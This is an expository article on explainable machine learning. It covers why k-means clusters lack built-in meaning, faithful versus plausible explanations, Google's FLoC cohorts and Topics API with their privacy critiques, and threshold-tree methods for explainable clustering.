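# Explaining machine-learning clusters and outputs, and whether developers should be required to do it

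## What clusters are and what it means to explain an output

Machine-learning systems sort data into groups and produce scores, decisions and text. People act on these outputs. An advertiser buys access to a group of web users, or a bank turns down a loan because of a score. Often nobody involved can say what the members of the group have in common, or what lowered the score. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to supply these answers, and lawmakers have begun to ask whether the companies that build the systems should have to supply them. But there are several kinds of explanation, and requiring companies to provide one kind may not help a person who needs another. This difficulty is clearest in clustering, where the output has no stated meaning.

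### How k-means forms groups

Clustering means dividing items into groups of similar items without any list of correct answers to learn from. Each item enters as a row of numbers, called features; for a customer these might be age, income and number of purchases. A cluster is a group that an algorithm puts together because its members lie close to one another by some measure. A common method is k-means, in which the user decides beforehand how many groups there will be and calls that number k. Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, describe the standard procedure:

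1. Place k centres, typically on k random data points.
2. Assign each item to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

The aim is to make one quantity small, the total squared distance from the items to their nearest centres:

$$\varphi = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

Here X is the set of items and C the set of centres. Take six customers whose only feature is the number of purchases they made last year: 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12. Let k be 2, and suppose the starting centres are poorly placed, at 1 and 2. The customer with one purchase is assigned to the centre at 1 and everybody else to the centre at 2, which then moves to their average, 7.6. The customers with 2 and 3 purchases are now nearer to the centre at 1, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 11, nobody switches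 again, and the procedure stops. The sum of squared distances, φ, has fallen from 246 at the first assignment to 4.

Neither repeated step can raise the cost, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the items, so k-means always stops, though not always at the best division. Arthur and Vassilvitskii ran it 20 times on 10,000 artificial points scattered tightly around ten well-separated centres. With random starts, the average final cost was 10,898 and the lowest was about 2,527. Two true groups had merged early, and k-means could not split them again. When the researchers kept the data and the number of groups the same but made distant points more likely to become starting centres, the average cost dropped to about 5.

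### Why a cluster has no built-in meaning

The cost formula does not refer to customers, illnesses or species, or indicate how many groups exist. If k-means is set to find three groups among the six customers above, it can split off the customer with 12 purchases, which lowers the cost from 4 to 2.5, although no third kind of customer has appeared. The lowest possible cost keeps falling as centres are added, until every item has its own centre and the cost is zero.

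The method also returns groups when the data contain none. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, generated 2,000 rows of random numbers with six features each and ran k-means on them. The silhouette, a common quality index, compares how close items are to their own cluster and to the next nearest one; values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated groups. On the random data it stayed between about 0.12 and 0.135 and was highest at ten clusters. Yet a plot of the ten average profiles looked like ten distinct types of person. Rerunning k-means from different random starts showed that the groups were not real, because the runs produced quite different groups.

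Getting the same clusters on every run doesn't show that the groups are real either. In another simulation, Pinto and colleagues made the six features rise and fall together, as scores on related psychological questionnaires tend to do, again with no subgroups. K-means cut the elongated cloud of points in half and found the same two halves on every run. They then used real answers from 8,360 university students on six anxiety-related scales. K-means split the sample into 4,237 students with low scores throughout and 4,123 with high scores, and the split was almost perfectly repeatable. They interpret it as a line drawn across a continuous range, which seems right given how closely it resembles the simulation. They don't dismiss k-means, because on artificial data with five real groups it found all five, and the silhouette rose to about 0.82.

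The units of measurement also affect which clusters form. Wongoutong (2024), in *The impact of neglecting feature scaling in k-means clustering*, clustered 342 penguins of three species by three lengths in millimetres and body mass in grams. Mass runs into the thousands, so it dominated the distances, and the clusters matched the true species for only 56% of the birds. After Wongoutong put every feature on a common scale, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the match rose to 96%. On a well-known set of iris measurements, all in the same unit, the same scaling lowered agreement from 89% to 85%. Wongoutong could compute these figures only because the species were already known, so an analyst who clusters data to discover unknown groups can't check the results this way.

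Changing the distance measure can change the apparent number of groups. Pinto and colleagues simulated laboratory measurements of five cell types, two of them deliberately similar. Ordinary k-means, which uses straight-line distance, got its best silhouette score with two clusters, while a variant that compares the angles between items got its best with four. A biologist who knew the cells might still divide them into five groups.

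### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that part of the problem with these choices extends beyond k-means, so a better algorithm would not remove it. He proved that no method that takes the distances between items and returns a single division into groups can satisfy three reasonable-looking conditions at once. Scale invariance requires the groups to stay the same when every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor, as when kilometres are converted to miles. Richness requires every possible division of the items to be the result for some set of distances. Consistency requires the method to return the same groups when distances within them shrink or stay the same and distances between them grow or stay the same.

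A short argument shows the conflict. Richness means that the method puts all items in one group for some set of distances, A, and puts each item in its own group for another set, B. If we multiply all the distances in B by a small enough number, each becomes shorter than the corresponding distance in A. Scale invariance requires the items to remain separate. But we can also get these smaller distances by starting from A and moving the members of its single group closer together, so consistency requires one group, and the method cannot return both groupings.

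Any two of the conditions can hold together. When the user fixes k, k-means violates richness because it always returns k groups. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) showed in *Clustering Redemption* that k-means also violates consistency, even on data with very clear clusters.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, attribute the contradiction largely to Kleinberg's formal set-up, and reject some readers' conclusion that nobody can define clustering. They argue that pulling the members of a group together should not make that grouping worse, but may make a different grouping even better. They therefore apply similar conditions to a score for the quality of a given clustering, and these conditions can all be met together. Cohen-Addad and colleagues still apply the conditions to clustering methods, but require a method to return the same groups after such a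 change only if the natural number of groups has stayed the same. Their conditions can also be met together.

Another way to avoid the impossibility theorem is to return groups within groups. If a cluster tightens into two dense halves, a single division must either keep it whole or split it, but a hierarchy can record both the whole and the halves. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, proved that hierarchical versions of the three conditions are compatible and that infinitely many methods satisfy them. These methods can disagree, although all of them recover groups that lie far enough apart. Part of the answer to "why these groups?" will therefore often be that an analyst chose this method, but the impossibility theorem doesn't make clusters arbitrary or useless. The answer carries more weight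 when other methods find the same groups.

### Scores with a named target

A credit score is a different kind of output. A lender builds one by fitting a model to records of past borrowers, including whether each repaid. The model predicts repayment from income, existing debts and similar facts. This is supervised learning, and the recorded outcome is the target. The score therefore has a stated meaning, such as the estimated chance that an applicant will miss payments within two years, and the lender can later compare it with what borrowers did. But the score may come without its grounds, meaning which facts about the applicant raised or lowered it, and by how much.

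K-means is nearly the opposite case. We know the exact immediate reason an item belongs to a cluster, which is that the cluster's centre was the nearest one, but nobody has said what the cluster stands for. With hundreds of features, even the exact reason doesn't help a reader much. Analysts therefore often train a second model to predict which items belong to a cluster, and then try to explain that model.

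Either kind of output can be explained with an interpretable model or with a post-hoc explanation. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read, like a table that adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about an applicant; for clusters, it can be a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after a black box has produced its output. A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The widely used post-hoc method LIME, for example, generates artificial items around the one in question and runs the black box on all of them. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the closest items, and shows that model to the reader as the explanation.

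Such accounts can be correct and still leave out what matters most. In *Beyond Feature Importance*, Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026) built 120 artificial clusters, each with a known pattern, such as two features that rise together. They tested LIME and two other common techniques on these clusters. The technique that ranked features best, which trains a second model to predict cluster membership, usually put the right features at the top, but none of the three reliably recovered the whole pattern. A doctor using them on a group of patients might learn that two measurements matter without learning that they rise together.

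### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep these criteria apart, because an explanation can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the bank tells her the reason was her short credit history. That explanation is plausible but not faithful, and she may spend two years building up a credit history without improving her chances.

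Faithfulness also differs from correctness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong prediction can still come with a faithful account of how the model reached it, which is useful to anyone trying to repair the model. The danger is a wrong answer with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They cite experiments in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was incorrect. Plausibility also depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary that impresses a patient may seem like nonsense to a doctor.

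Asking readers whether they are satisfied therefore tests only plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the model or its input. If the explanation is that certain words led a model to call a review positive, they can delete those words and run the model again. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one is deleted, which counts against the explanation. But deleting words also makes the text unnatural, which may itself affect the model's output. A cruder check is to replace the numbers a model learned in training with random ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, citing earlier experiments, that if an explanation stays the same after this change, it explains nothing about the model.

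No single test can settle whether an explanation is faithful. The available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. A law that required only "faithful explanations" would therefore leave much of the decision about which explanations comply to whoever chose the test.

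### Four questions and four audiences

Someone who asks for an explanation may be asking any of four questions, and each takes a different form for a cluster than for a score.

| Question | Asked about a cluster of customers | Asked about a credit score |
|---|---|---|
| What does this group or output mean? | What do the customers in group 7 have in common? | Is 580 a chance of default, a rank or something else? |
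| Why did this item receive it? | Which features put this customer nearest to centre 7? | Which facts lowered this applicant's score? |
| What would change it? | How different would her purchases have to be for another group? | Would paying off one loan be enough? |
| Was it right? | Is group 7 a real type of customer, and does she belong in it? | Were the data correct, and was the score a fair basis for refusal? |

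A counterfactual explanation answers "What would change it?" by stating how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. It can give a person recourse, meaning the ability to change a decision by changing their own circumstances. The question "Was it right?" belongs to contestation, which means challenging a decision as wrong. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt, for example, needs to contest the decision rather than get advice on paying off the debt.

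The developer (the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) builds the system or puts it on the market, and usually asks why an item received its output, since a bad reason points to a fault that can still be fixed. The deployer uses the system to make or support decisions and mostly needs to know what the output means. A caseworker looking at a risk score of 7, for instance, has to know what the score measures. An affected person tends to ask what would change the decision or whether it was right, and in some places the law entitles them to an explanation. These interests overlap in practice. For example, an affected person can rarely challenge a decision without some idea of why it went against them.

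A regulator also asks whether outputs were right, but usually about thousands of decisions together. A model may reject too many reliable borrowers from one district even though each refusal letter looks reasonable. To find this out, the regulator has to compare the decisions with what later happened to the borrowers, and an explanation of a single score doesn't include that comparison.

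## Google's advertising cohorts, which had numbers but no names

In 2021 Google tested Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), an advertising system that sorted people into more than 30,000 groups, or cohorts, and gave each one a number but no description. Google's Chrome browser assigned each user to a cohort based on their recent browsing, and gave websites only the cohort's number.

Google wanted FLoC to replace third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser across the many websites where it has content and build up a record of what the user reads. Other browsers had begun to block these cookies, but publishers earned a lot from them. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) cites a 2019 Google experiment in which the 500 largest publishers lost 52% of their revenue on average when the cookies were disabled.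 With FLoC, advertisers would still learn something about a visitor's interests, but would see the visitor as one of a group of several thousand people instead of as an individual.

### How Chrome computed a cohort

Chromium's *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*, Google's technical account of the trial, describes the procedure:

1. Chrome lists the domains (such as example.com) that the user visited in the past seven days, counting only sites that load advertising or use FLoC. It ignores which pages the user read. If the list has fewer than seven domains, Chrome reports no cohort.
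2. It converts each domain name into 50 random-looking numbers, some positive and some negative. Every copy of Chrome produces the same 50 numbers for the same domain.
3. It adds these lists together and keeps only the sign of each total, which gives a string of 50 ones and zeros. This technique is called SimHash.
4. A Google server counts how many users have each string. It divides them by the first digit, then divides each half by the second digit, and so on. It stops wherever another split would leave a cohort with fewer than 2,000 of the users whose synced data Google can count.
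5. Google numbers the cohorts and sends the list to every browser, which looks up its own string.

Suppose each domain had only three numbers, and a gardening site had (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and a travel site (−0.2, −0.9, 0.4). A user who visited both would get totals of (0.6, −1.2, 0.9), or 101 if we write 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one. A second user who visited those two sites and a news site with (0.1, 0.5, −1.1) would get (0.7, −0.7, −0.2), or 100. The two strings have the same first two digits, so a cohort of everybody whose string starts with 10 would include both users.

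In general, the chance that two users agree on any one digit is

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

where m and n are the numbers of domains the two users visited and s is the number they have in common. If each visited ten domains and they share eight, the chance is about 80% per digit. But the trial's cohorts used between 13 and 20 digits, all of which had to match, so these two users would end up in the same cohort only 1% to 5% of the time. That is still far more often than two users with no domain in common, whose chance is at most 1 in 8,192. Similar people were therefore more likely to share a cohort, although most pairs of similar people did not.

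The trial produced 33,872 cohorts. Google's engineers chose the model's only two settings, the minimum cohort size and the way Chrome generated the random numbers. Different random numbers would have divided the same people differently.

### How advertisers could learn what a number meant

The procedure doesn't require anyone to know what a cohort's members are interested in. Google's *Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC)*, a page for Chrome users, illustrates a cohort with the example of thousands of people who recently visited sites about gardening and overseas travel. The statistics Google published about the trial's actual cohorts cover their number and size but not their members' interests.

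Google could also judge whether cohorts were useful without naming them. *Evaluation of Cohort Algorithms for the FLoC API* reports tests of several clustering methods on film ratings, song choices and the company's own advertising data. In each case the members of a cohort were more alike than the members of random groups. Advertisers mostly need this kind of similarity. If 2% of all visitors to an outdoor shop buy a tent, but 8% of those from cohort 21,004 do, the shop can pay to advertise tents to that cohort elsewhere on the web without finding out which sites its members have visited.

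A company with many such records could sell what it had learned. *Privacy analysis of FLoC*, from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, describes a possible service that would tell any website whether people with a given cohort number like cars. An engineer at the advertising company Criteo, quoted in Digiday's *‘We can’t un-FLoC ourselves’*, pointed out that anyone could learn what a number meant more directly, by imitating the browsing of the kind of person they wanted to find and seeing which number Chrome assigned.

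According to Digiday's *Google considers switching FLoC to a topic-based approach*, advertising agencies and technology firms collected cohort numbers during the trial and compared them with user profiles they already had. But *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) mentions advertisers' concerns about how to interpret the numbers. Google evidently expected the numbers to acquire meanings, because it kept the boundaries between cohorts fixed even when some cohorts shrank. Chromium's explanation is that redrawing them would change what the existing numbers meant.

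The people in the cohorts had no comparable way to find out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2021), a US digital-rights group that opposed FLoC from the start, described the cohort label as "inscrutable at a glance but rich with meaning to those in the know." Even a user who discovered that cohort 21,004 was the tent cohort would have learned about the group's average behaviour, which might not match their own, since 92% of the cohort's visitors in the example bought no tent.

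### Google's test for sensitive cohorts

Since nobody chose the groups, some of them might have consisted largely of people with an illness or a particular religion. Google therefore checked each cohort before using it. It took its list of sensitive categories from its existing advertising rules, which forbid targeting by race, religion, political affiliation, sexual interests or personal hardships such as health problems. The check compared how often a cohort's members visited web pages in each category with how often all users did. As Berke and Calacci set out the rule, Google blocked cohort C if, for any sensitive category X,

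$$f_C(X) - f(X) > t$$

Here f_C(X) is the frequency of visits to category X within the cohort, f(X) is the frequency among all users, and t is a threshold that Google set at 0.1. If the frequency for medical pages were 5% among all users, Google would block any cohort where it exceeded 15%. A lower threshold protects more people but leaves advertisers with fewer cohorts, so Google had used synced Chrome histories to estimate how many cohorts it would lose at different thresholds. In the trial it blocked 792 cohorts, or 2.3%. For members of those cohorts, Chrome returned no number and no explanation.

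Google told users that it dropped these cohorts "without learning which sensitive topics" were involved. The test gave a yes or no for each cohort, so even the blocked cohorts remained unexplained.

The rule is weak for rare subjects because it uses the difference between two frequencies rather than their ratio. If a category had a frequency of 0.1% among all users and 9% in one cohort, the cohort would pass, even though its members visited such pages ninety times as often as users overall.

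Mozilla raised other problems. The list of sensitive categories may be incomplete, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Visits to an ordinary site may correlate with a sensitive trait. A cohort may also look normal as a whole while its French-speaking members visit a sensitive type of site unusually often, and a tracker that knows a visitor's language could exploit this. In February 2021, Amy Guy reviewed the proposal for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, and asked for a list that could vary by region and did not depend on one company.

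It's hard to fix the test without creating another privacy problem. Google looked at which websites people visited, not who they were, so a cohort could be mostly of one race and still pass. EFF objected that to check for this directly, Google would have to audit cohorts against data on users' race, religion, health and finances. Mozilla's researchers saw a similar problem with the existing test, which depended on the browser maker's ability to analyse browsing histories (The Hacker News, 2021).

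### The critics' predictions and Berke and Calacci's measurements

Google started the trial on 30 March 2021 in ten countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, and picked users at random. EFF complained that Google had silently turned FLoC on in millions of browsers, whose users could opt out only by disabling third-party cookies. Websites could ask Chrome to ignore visits to them when calculating cohorts. Adalytics' *Who is sharing data with Google's FLoC ad algorithm?* checked 100,000 popular domains a week into the trial and found that only ten had done so. One was the site of the browser maker Brave, which called FLoC bad for privacy and for websites' business. According to How-To Geek, no other browser maker planned to adopt FLoC.

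EFF also expected cohorts to correlate with age, income or ethnicity, which would let advertisers discriminate and then claim they had only targeted behaviour. Someone who never saw a job advertisement because of their cohort number would have had little basis for a complaint.

Another objection was that the numbers would help companies identify individuals. Trackers already combine details such as a browser's language and operating system into a "fingerprint". Mozilla gave the example of a technique that divides people into about 8,000 groups, which is too coarse to identify anyone by itself. Within a cohort of 10,000 people, it would leave groups of one or two on average. The weekly updates made this worse, because a tracker could record a browser's numbers over several weeks. Thousands of people might share this week's number, but far fewer would share the last four.

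Berke and Calacci tested this after Google had dropped FLoC. They used a year of browsing records, from 2017, from 93,808 US computers whose owners had agreed to tracking in return for cash prizes and free software. They rebuilt the trial's algorithm, kept the minimum cohort size of 2,000, and split the records into 305,312 four-week samples. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence of cohort numbers after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four.

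This happened so fast because the number of possible cohort sequences multiplies each week. Berke and Calacci's data produced only about 100 cohorts a week, but 100 cohorts allow a million sequences over three weeks and 100 million over four. Google's 33,872 cohorts would have allowed more than a billion in two weeks. Berke and Calacci therefore think their figures understate the risk, and they found that it rose as they added users, because more users meant more cohorts. They did assume that Chrome would recompute cohorts every week. A tracker would also have had to observe the same person on the same sites week after week, so the figures show how many people it could have singled out under good conditions for tracking. Even so, this is strong evidence against a system meant to hide people in a crowd.

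The researchers did not confirm the prediction that cohorts would differ by race and household income, although browsing clearly did. They built 520 samples that matched the US population, computed small cohorts in each, and applied Google's sensitivity rule to race and income instead of website categories. No more cohorts broke the rule than if people had been assigned at random.

Berke and Calacci suggest three possible reasons: the differences in browsing were too small to matter, FLoC grouped people by interests unrelated to race and income, or FLoC did not group people effectively at all. The last seems quite possible, because SimHash often separates people with similar histories. However, in its own evaluation, which used different data, Google had called cohorts a strong signal for targeting, including by "demographics". Berke and Calacci also warn that their sample was small and that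 another method might find a link. It remains unclear whether the real cohorts had demographic meanings, or much meaning at all.

### Topics, a list of named interests

By the summer of 2021 Google was considering changing FLoC. Josh Karlin, one of the engineers leading the work, said at a technical meeting that July that a cohort number was "still hard to express and still hard to understand", Digiday reported. He also acknowledged that FLoC made fingerprinting easier, and suggested using perhaps 256 topics.

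Google announced the replacement, Topics, on 25 January 2022. *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox* (Goel, 2022) described how the browser would use each week's browsing to select a handful of interests, such as "Fitness" or "Travel & Transportation", and delete them after three weeks. A participating website would receive up to three interests, one from each of those weeks. The interests came from a public list of about 350, which people had compiled without sensitive categories such as race and gender. Users could see their interests, remove any they disliked or turn the feature off.

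According to Google's developer documentation, the change was a response to concerns that cohorts could identify users or link them to sensitive subjects, and to requests for a system that users could understand. To make identification harder, Chrome picked each topic at random from the user's top five for the week, so two websites would often receive different ones. It also sent an entirely random topic 5% of the time.

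The names in Topics were useful because they were part of the system. If an analyst had studied cohort 21,004 and called it "campers", that would have been a post-hoc explanation and might have been wrong. With Topics, Chrome sent the word "Fitness" itself, so users who opened their settings could see what Chrome might send to websites about them, apart from the random topics, but not what advertisers inferred from it. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objected that Google had not explained how it would check whether a harmless-looking topic could be a proxy for a sensitive trait.

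Advertisers lost detail in exchange, because a cohort could in principle capture a combination of habits that nobody had named, whereas Topics could report only what was on the list. Someone training for a first marathon and someone taking short walks on a doctor's advice might both come under "Running & Walking". Three topics together restored some of the detail, but Google conceded in its request for a technical review, in W3C's *Early design review for the Topics API*, that the system's usefulness "isn't yet clear".

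Critics disagreed about whether Topics was an improvement on FLoC. EFF considered it somewhat better because the list of topics was public and users could opt out easily. Brave thought it was worse in some ways. FLoC gave every advertiser the same information, but under Topics a company learned only about interests connected with pages where it was present, which favoured large companies such as Google.

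Topics did not last either. In July 2024, Google decided to keep supporting third-party cookies in Chrome (Fortune, 2024). On 17 October 2025, it announced that it would retire Topics and most of the related technologies, citing "low levels of adoption" (quoted in PPC Land). Advertisers could still use cookies to follow individuals, so they had little reason to switch to a coarser system. The low adoption is therefore weak evidence on whether groups that users can understand are also precise enough for advertisers.

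## Clusters defined by short decision trees

Google could name the interests in Topics because people had drawn up the list beforehand. An analyst looking for unknown groups has no such list, but can still require that a short rule describe each group. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing k-means clusters with a small decision tree. Each branching point compares one feature with one threshold, for example whether a customer made more than 10 purchases. Each of the k end points, or leaves, is a cluster. A reader can see why a customer belongs to a cluster by following the branches from the top of the tree to the leaf, which might give the reason "more than 10 purchases and younger than 35".

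K-means clusters can't be described this way, because the distance to a centre combines every feature in the data. A tree with k leaves has k − 1 branching points, so it uses at most k − 1 features, even if the data contain hundreds. The rule also shows what would change the result. For example, a 30-year-old with 10 purchases would join the cluster above by making one more purchase.

The drawback is that the best clusters may not fit any such rule. For example, suppose six points have two features each, and k-means puts (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) in one cluster, centred at (1,1), and (2,4), (3,3) and (4,2) in another, centred at (3,3). The total squared distance to the centres is 8. Adding the two features distinguishes the clusters, since the sum is 2 for every point in the first and 6 for every point in the second. But no threshold on a single feature separates them, because on each feature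 both clusters contain a point with the value 2.

With one threshold, the best split is at 1.5 on the first feature, tied with three others. It keeps (0,2) and (1,1) together and moves (2,0) in with the other three points. After we recompute the centres, the squared distances from the points to their centres add up to 1 in the small group and 11.5 in the large one. The total is 12.5, about 1.56 times the total for the k-means clusters.

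### Iterative Mistake Minimization

Dasgupta and colleagues build the tree with an algorithm they call Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM). It starts from ordinary k-means clusters and looks for the thresholds that disturb them least:

1. Run k-means, keep its k centres, and label each item with its nearest centre.
2. Consider every threshold on every feature that leaves at least one centre on each side.
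3. For each threshold, count the mistakes, meaning the items that would end up on the opposite side from their own centre. Choose the threshold with the fewest.
4. Split the data there, and ignore the mistaken items when choosing later thresholds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each part until every part contains exactly one centre.

Each part is then a leaf, and every item, including the mistakes, belongs to the leaf that its feature values lead to. The six-point example needs only one split. The threshold at 1.5 makes one mistake, the point (2,0), and no threshold between the centres makes fewer. In the researchers' five-cluster illustration, the four splits make 1, 2, 12 and 0 mistakes.

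Labelling the items with their k-means clusters and giving them to a standard decision-tree program can produce much worse clusters, as Dasgupta and colleagues show with an example. They place 500 points close to (−2,0), another 500 close to (2,0), and two outliers far above them, at (−2,v) and (2,v). For large v, the best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers. ID3, a standard program, first splits the large groups from each other, because that sorts the most labels correctly, but this split also separates the outliers. With only three leaves, at least one outlier must then share a leaf with a large group, and the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres rises without limit as v grows. IMM counts separating an outlier from its centre as a mistake, so it begins with a horizontal cut below the outliers, which makes no mistakes.

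The researchers also proved a limit on how much IMM can raise the k-means cost. A mistaken item ends up with the wrong centre, which raises the cost by an amount limited by the distance between the centres. If even the best threshold makes many mistakes, many items must already lie far from their own centres, so the original clusters already had a high cost. For a tree whose longest path has H branching points, the cost is at most 8Hk + 2 times that of the original clusters. H can be as large as k − 1, so this limit can grow with the square of the number of clusters. They proved a much better limit for two clusters, where some single threshold always gives a cost of at most four times the optimum.

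### The price of explainability

The price of explainability is the factor by which the cost rises when the clusters have to come from a threshold tree:

$$\text{price of explainability} = \frac{\text{cost of the best tree with } k \text{ leaves}}{\text{cost of the best unrestricted clustering}}$$

For the six points, this ratio is 12.5/8, or about 1.56. Researchers mostly study the worst case, the highest ratio possible for any data set with a given k.

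They know the most about k-medians, a relative of k-means that adds up plain distances instead of squared ones. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, analysed a very simple algorithm for it, which picks thresholds at random among those that separate at least two centres and stops when each centre has its own leaf. They proved that its average cost is at most

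$$1 + H_{k-1} = 1 + \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

times the cost of the original clusters. That is about 3.83 for 10 clusters and 6.18 for 100.

An example with one item shows where the sum comes from. Suppose the item's own centre is 1 unit away and nine other centres are 1,000 units away, each along a different feature. A random threshold will usually cut off one of the distant centres, because the gap between the item and a distant centre is much wider. The chance that it cuts off the near centre is about 1 in 9,000 while all nine distant centres remain, 1 in 8,000 when eight remain, and so on up to 1 in 1,000 when one remains. These chances add up to about 2.83 in 1,000. Losing the near centre leaves the item with a centre 1,000 units away, so this risk adds about 2.83 to the item's expected distance, which would otherwise be 1. Several research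 groups had found a proof for cases like this one, where every centre lies along its own feature. Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse.

No algorithm could improve much on this factor when k is large. Gupta and colleagues constructed data on which every threshold tree has a clustering cost at least about ln k times the optimum, and 1 + H(k−1) grows at the same rate. Their guarantee for random thresholds holds only on average, so an unlucky run may do worse. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that proved a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, can reach the same factor efficiently when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. The agent also designed trees that protect the privacy of the people in the data, with guarantees almost as good.

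The worst case is much worse for k-means, because squaring the distances makes distant mistakes count for far more. In the example above, a misplaced item would add 1,000² to the total instead of 1,000, while the chance of misplacing it would stay the same. Algorithms for k-means therefore have to choose their thresholds more carefully. Even so, on some data a tree's total squared distance exceeds that of the best unrestricted clustering by a factor that grows at least in proportion to k. Gupta and colleagues found an algorithm that keeps this factor from growing faster than k ln ln k, which is close, since ln ln k is still below 2 for a thousand clusters. They conjectured that the best achievable worst-case factor grows in proportion to k. They also cite an earlier result that the factor grows more slowly when the data have few features, for example roughly with the square root of k when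 there are four.

These bounds describe how bad the best tree can be, but an analyst also has to find a good tree for their data. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within about ½ ln k times that of the best tree. So an analyst who gets a high-cost tree can't be sure that no better one exists.

### Why typical data cost less

On real data, using a tree usually worsens the clustering by far less than these limits. Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020), in *ExKMC*, ran IMM on ten real and two artificial data sets and found that the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres was generally 5% to 30% higher than with ordinary k-means. The clear exception among the real data sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with individual pixels as features.

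Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering Beyond Worst-Case Guarantees*, offer an explanation for the low prices. They consider data that come from several overlapping groups and define an explainability-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{ENR} = \min_{a \neq b}\; \max_{j}\; \frac{(\mu_{aj} - \mu_{bj})^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Here μ_aj is the average of feature j in group a, and σ_j² is the variance of that feature within a group. For each pair of groups, we take the feature that separates them best, and the ratio is the value for the pair that is hardest to separate. Fleissner and colleagues proved that the k-medians price of explainability approaches 1 as this ratio grows, if the groups are symmetric and equally spread out. Their upper bound on how far the price exceeds 1 also rises with roughly the square of the number of groups.

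Suppose two groups of customers have average ages of 30 and 60, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each. The ratio is (30/5)², or 36. If the ages follow a bell curve, a threshold at 45 misplaces only about 0.1% of the customers. Now suppose the groups differ in 100 unrelated features, but by only 0.6 standard deviations in each. Together, the features separate the groups as well as age did, and k-means can use all of them at once. But the ratio is only 0.36, and the best threshold on any one feature misplaces 38% of the customers. Threshold trees therefore suit data in which a few features account for most of the difference between groups.

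### Trees with more leaves

Frost and colleagues' algorithm, ExKMC, lowers the cost by letting several leaves belong to the same cluster. It starts with the IMM tree and repeatedly adds the threshold that most reduces the distances between items and the original k-means centres they are assigned to, until the tree reaches a size chosen by the user. In the six-point example, the threshold at 1.5 had put (2,0) in the wrong group. Adding a threshold at 1 on the second feature separates (2,0) from that group, and the new leaf can take the label of its original cluster. The tree now has three leaves for two clusters and reproduces the k-means result exactly, at a cost of 8. However, the cluster around (1,1) now has a longer description: "first feature at most 1.5, or second feature at most 1".

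On all the data sets except CIFAR-10, trees with two to four times as many leaves as clusters came within 1% or 2% of the k-means cost. One example clusters messages from four internet discussion groups, using words as features. The IMM tree defines four clusters with three words. ExKMC expands it to eight leaves and seven words, and the clusters then match the groups' topics better. Makarychev and Shan studied a different relaxation, which allows slightly more clusters instead of more leaves per cluster. With 10% more clusters, the worst-case k-means factor grows with about the square of log k instead of with k.

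Deeper trees are harder to read, however. *Impossibility of Depth Reduction in Explainable Clustering* (Deng, Gavva and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 69 people, which found that the number of tests on the way to a leaf affected a tree's readability more than its other properties did. A tree with ten leaves can have as few as four tests on its longest path or as many as nine, but for some data a shallow tree gives worse clusters. Suppose one customer bought nothing and three others each bought a different product. A tree that gives all four their own cluster has to check the products one after another, so the customer who bought nothing gets an explanation with three tests. Any shallower tree puts two different customers in the same cluster, which raises the clustering cost above zero. This example, from Dasgupta and colleagues, needs more features as the number of clusters grows. Deng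 and colleagues proved that the problem can arise for any number of clusters with only two features. They arranged the clusters so that a tree has to separate them one at a time, and removing even one level can multiply the cost by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Splitting a feature into several intervals

Some data allow shallower trees if a branching point can have more than two branches. *Interpretable Clustering via Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees* (Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building such trees. It first divides each numerical feature into intervals by running k-means on that feature alone. It then lists the possible combinations of intervals, such as "aged 20 to 40 and high income", and calculates a penalty for using each one as a cluster. An optimisation program picks the set of combinations that has the lowest total penalty and covers every item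 exactly once. This method compares complete trees, whereas IMM chooses one threshold at a time and can't revise earlier choices.

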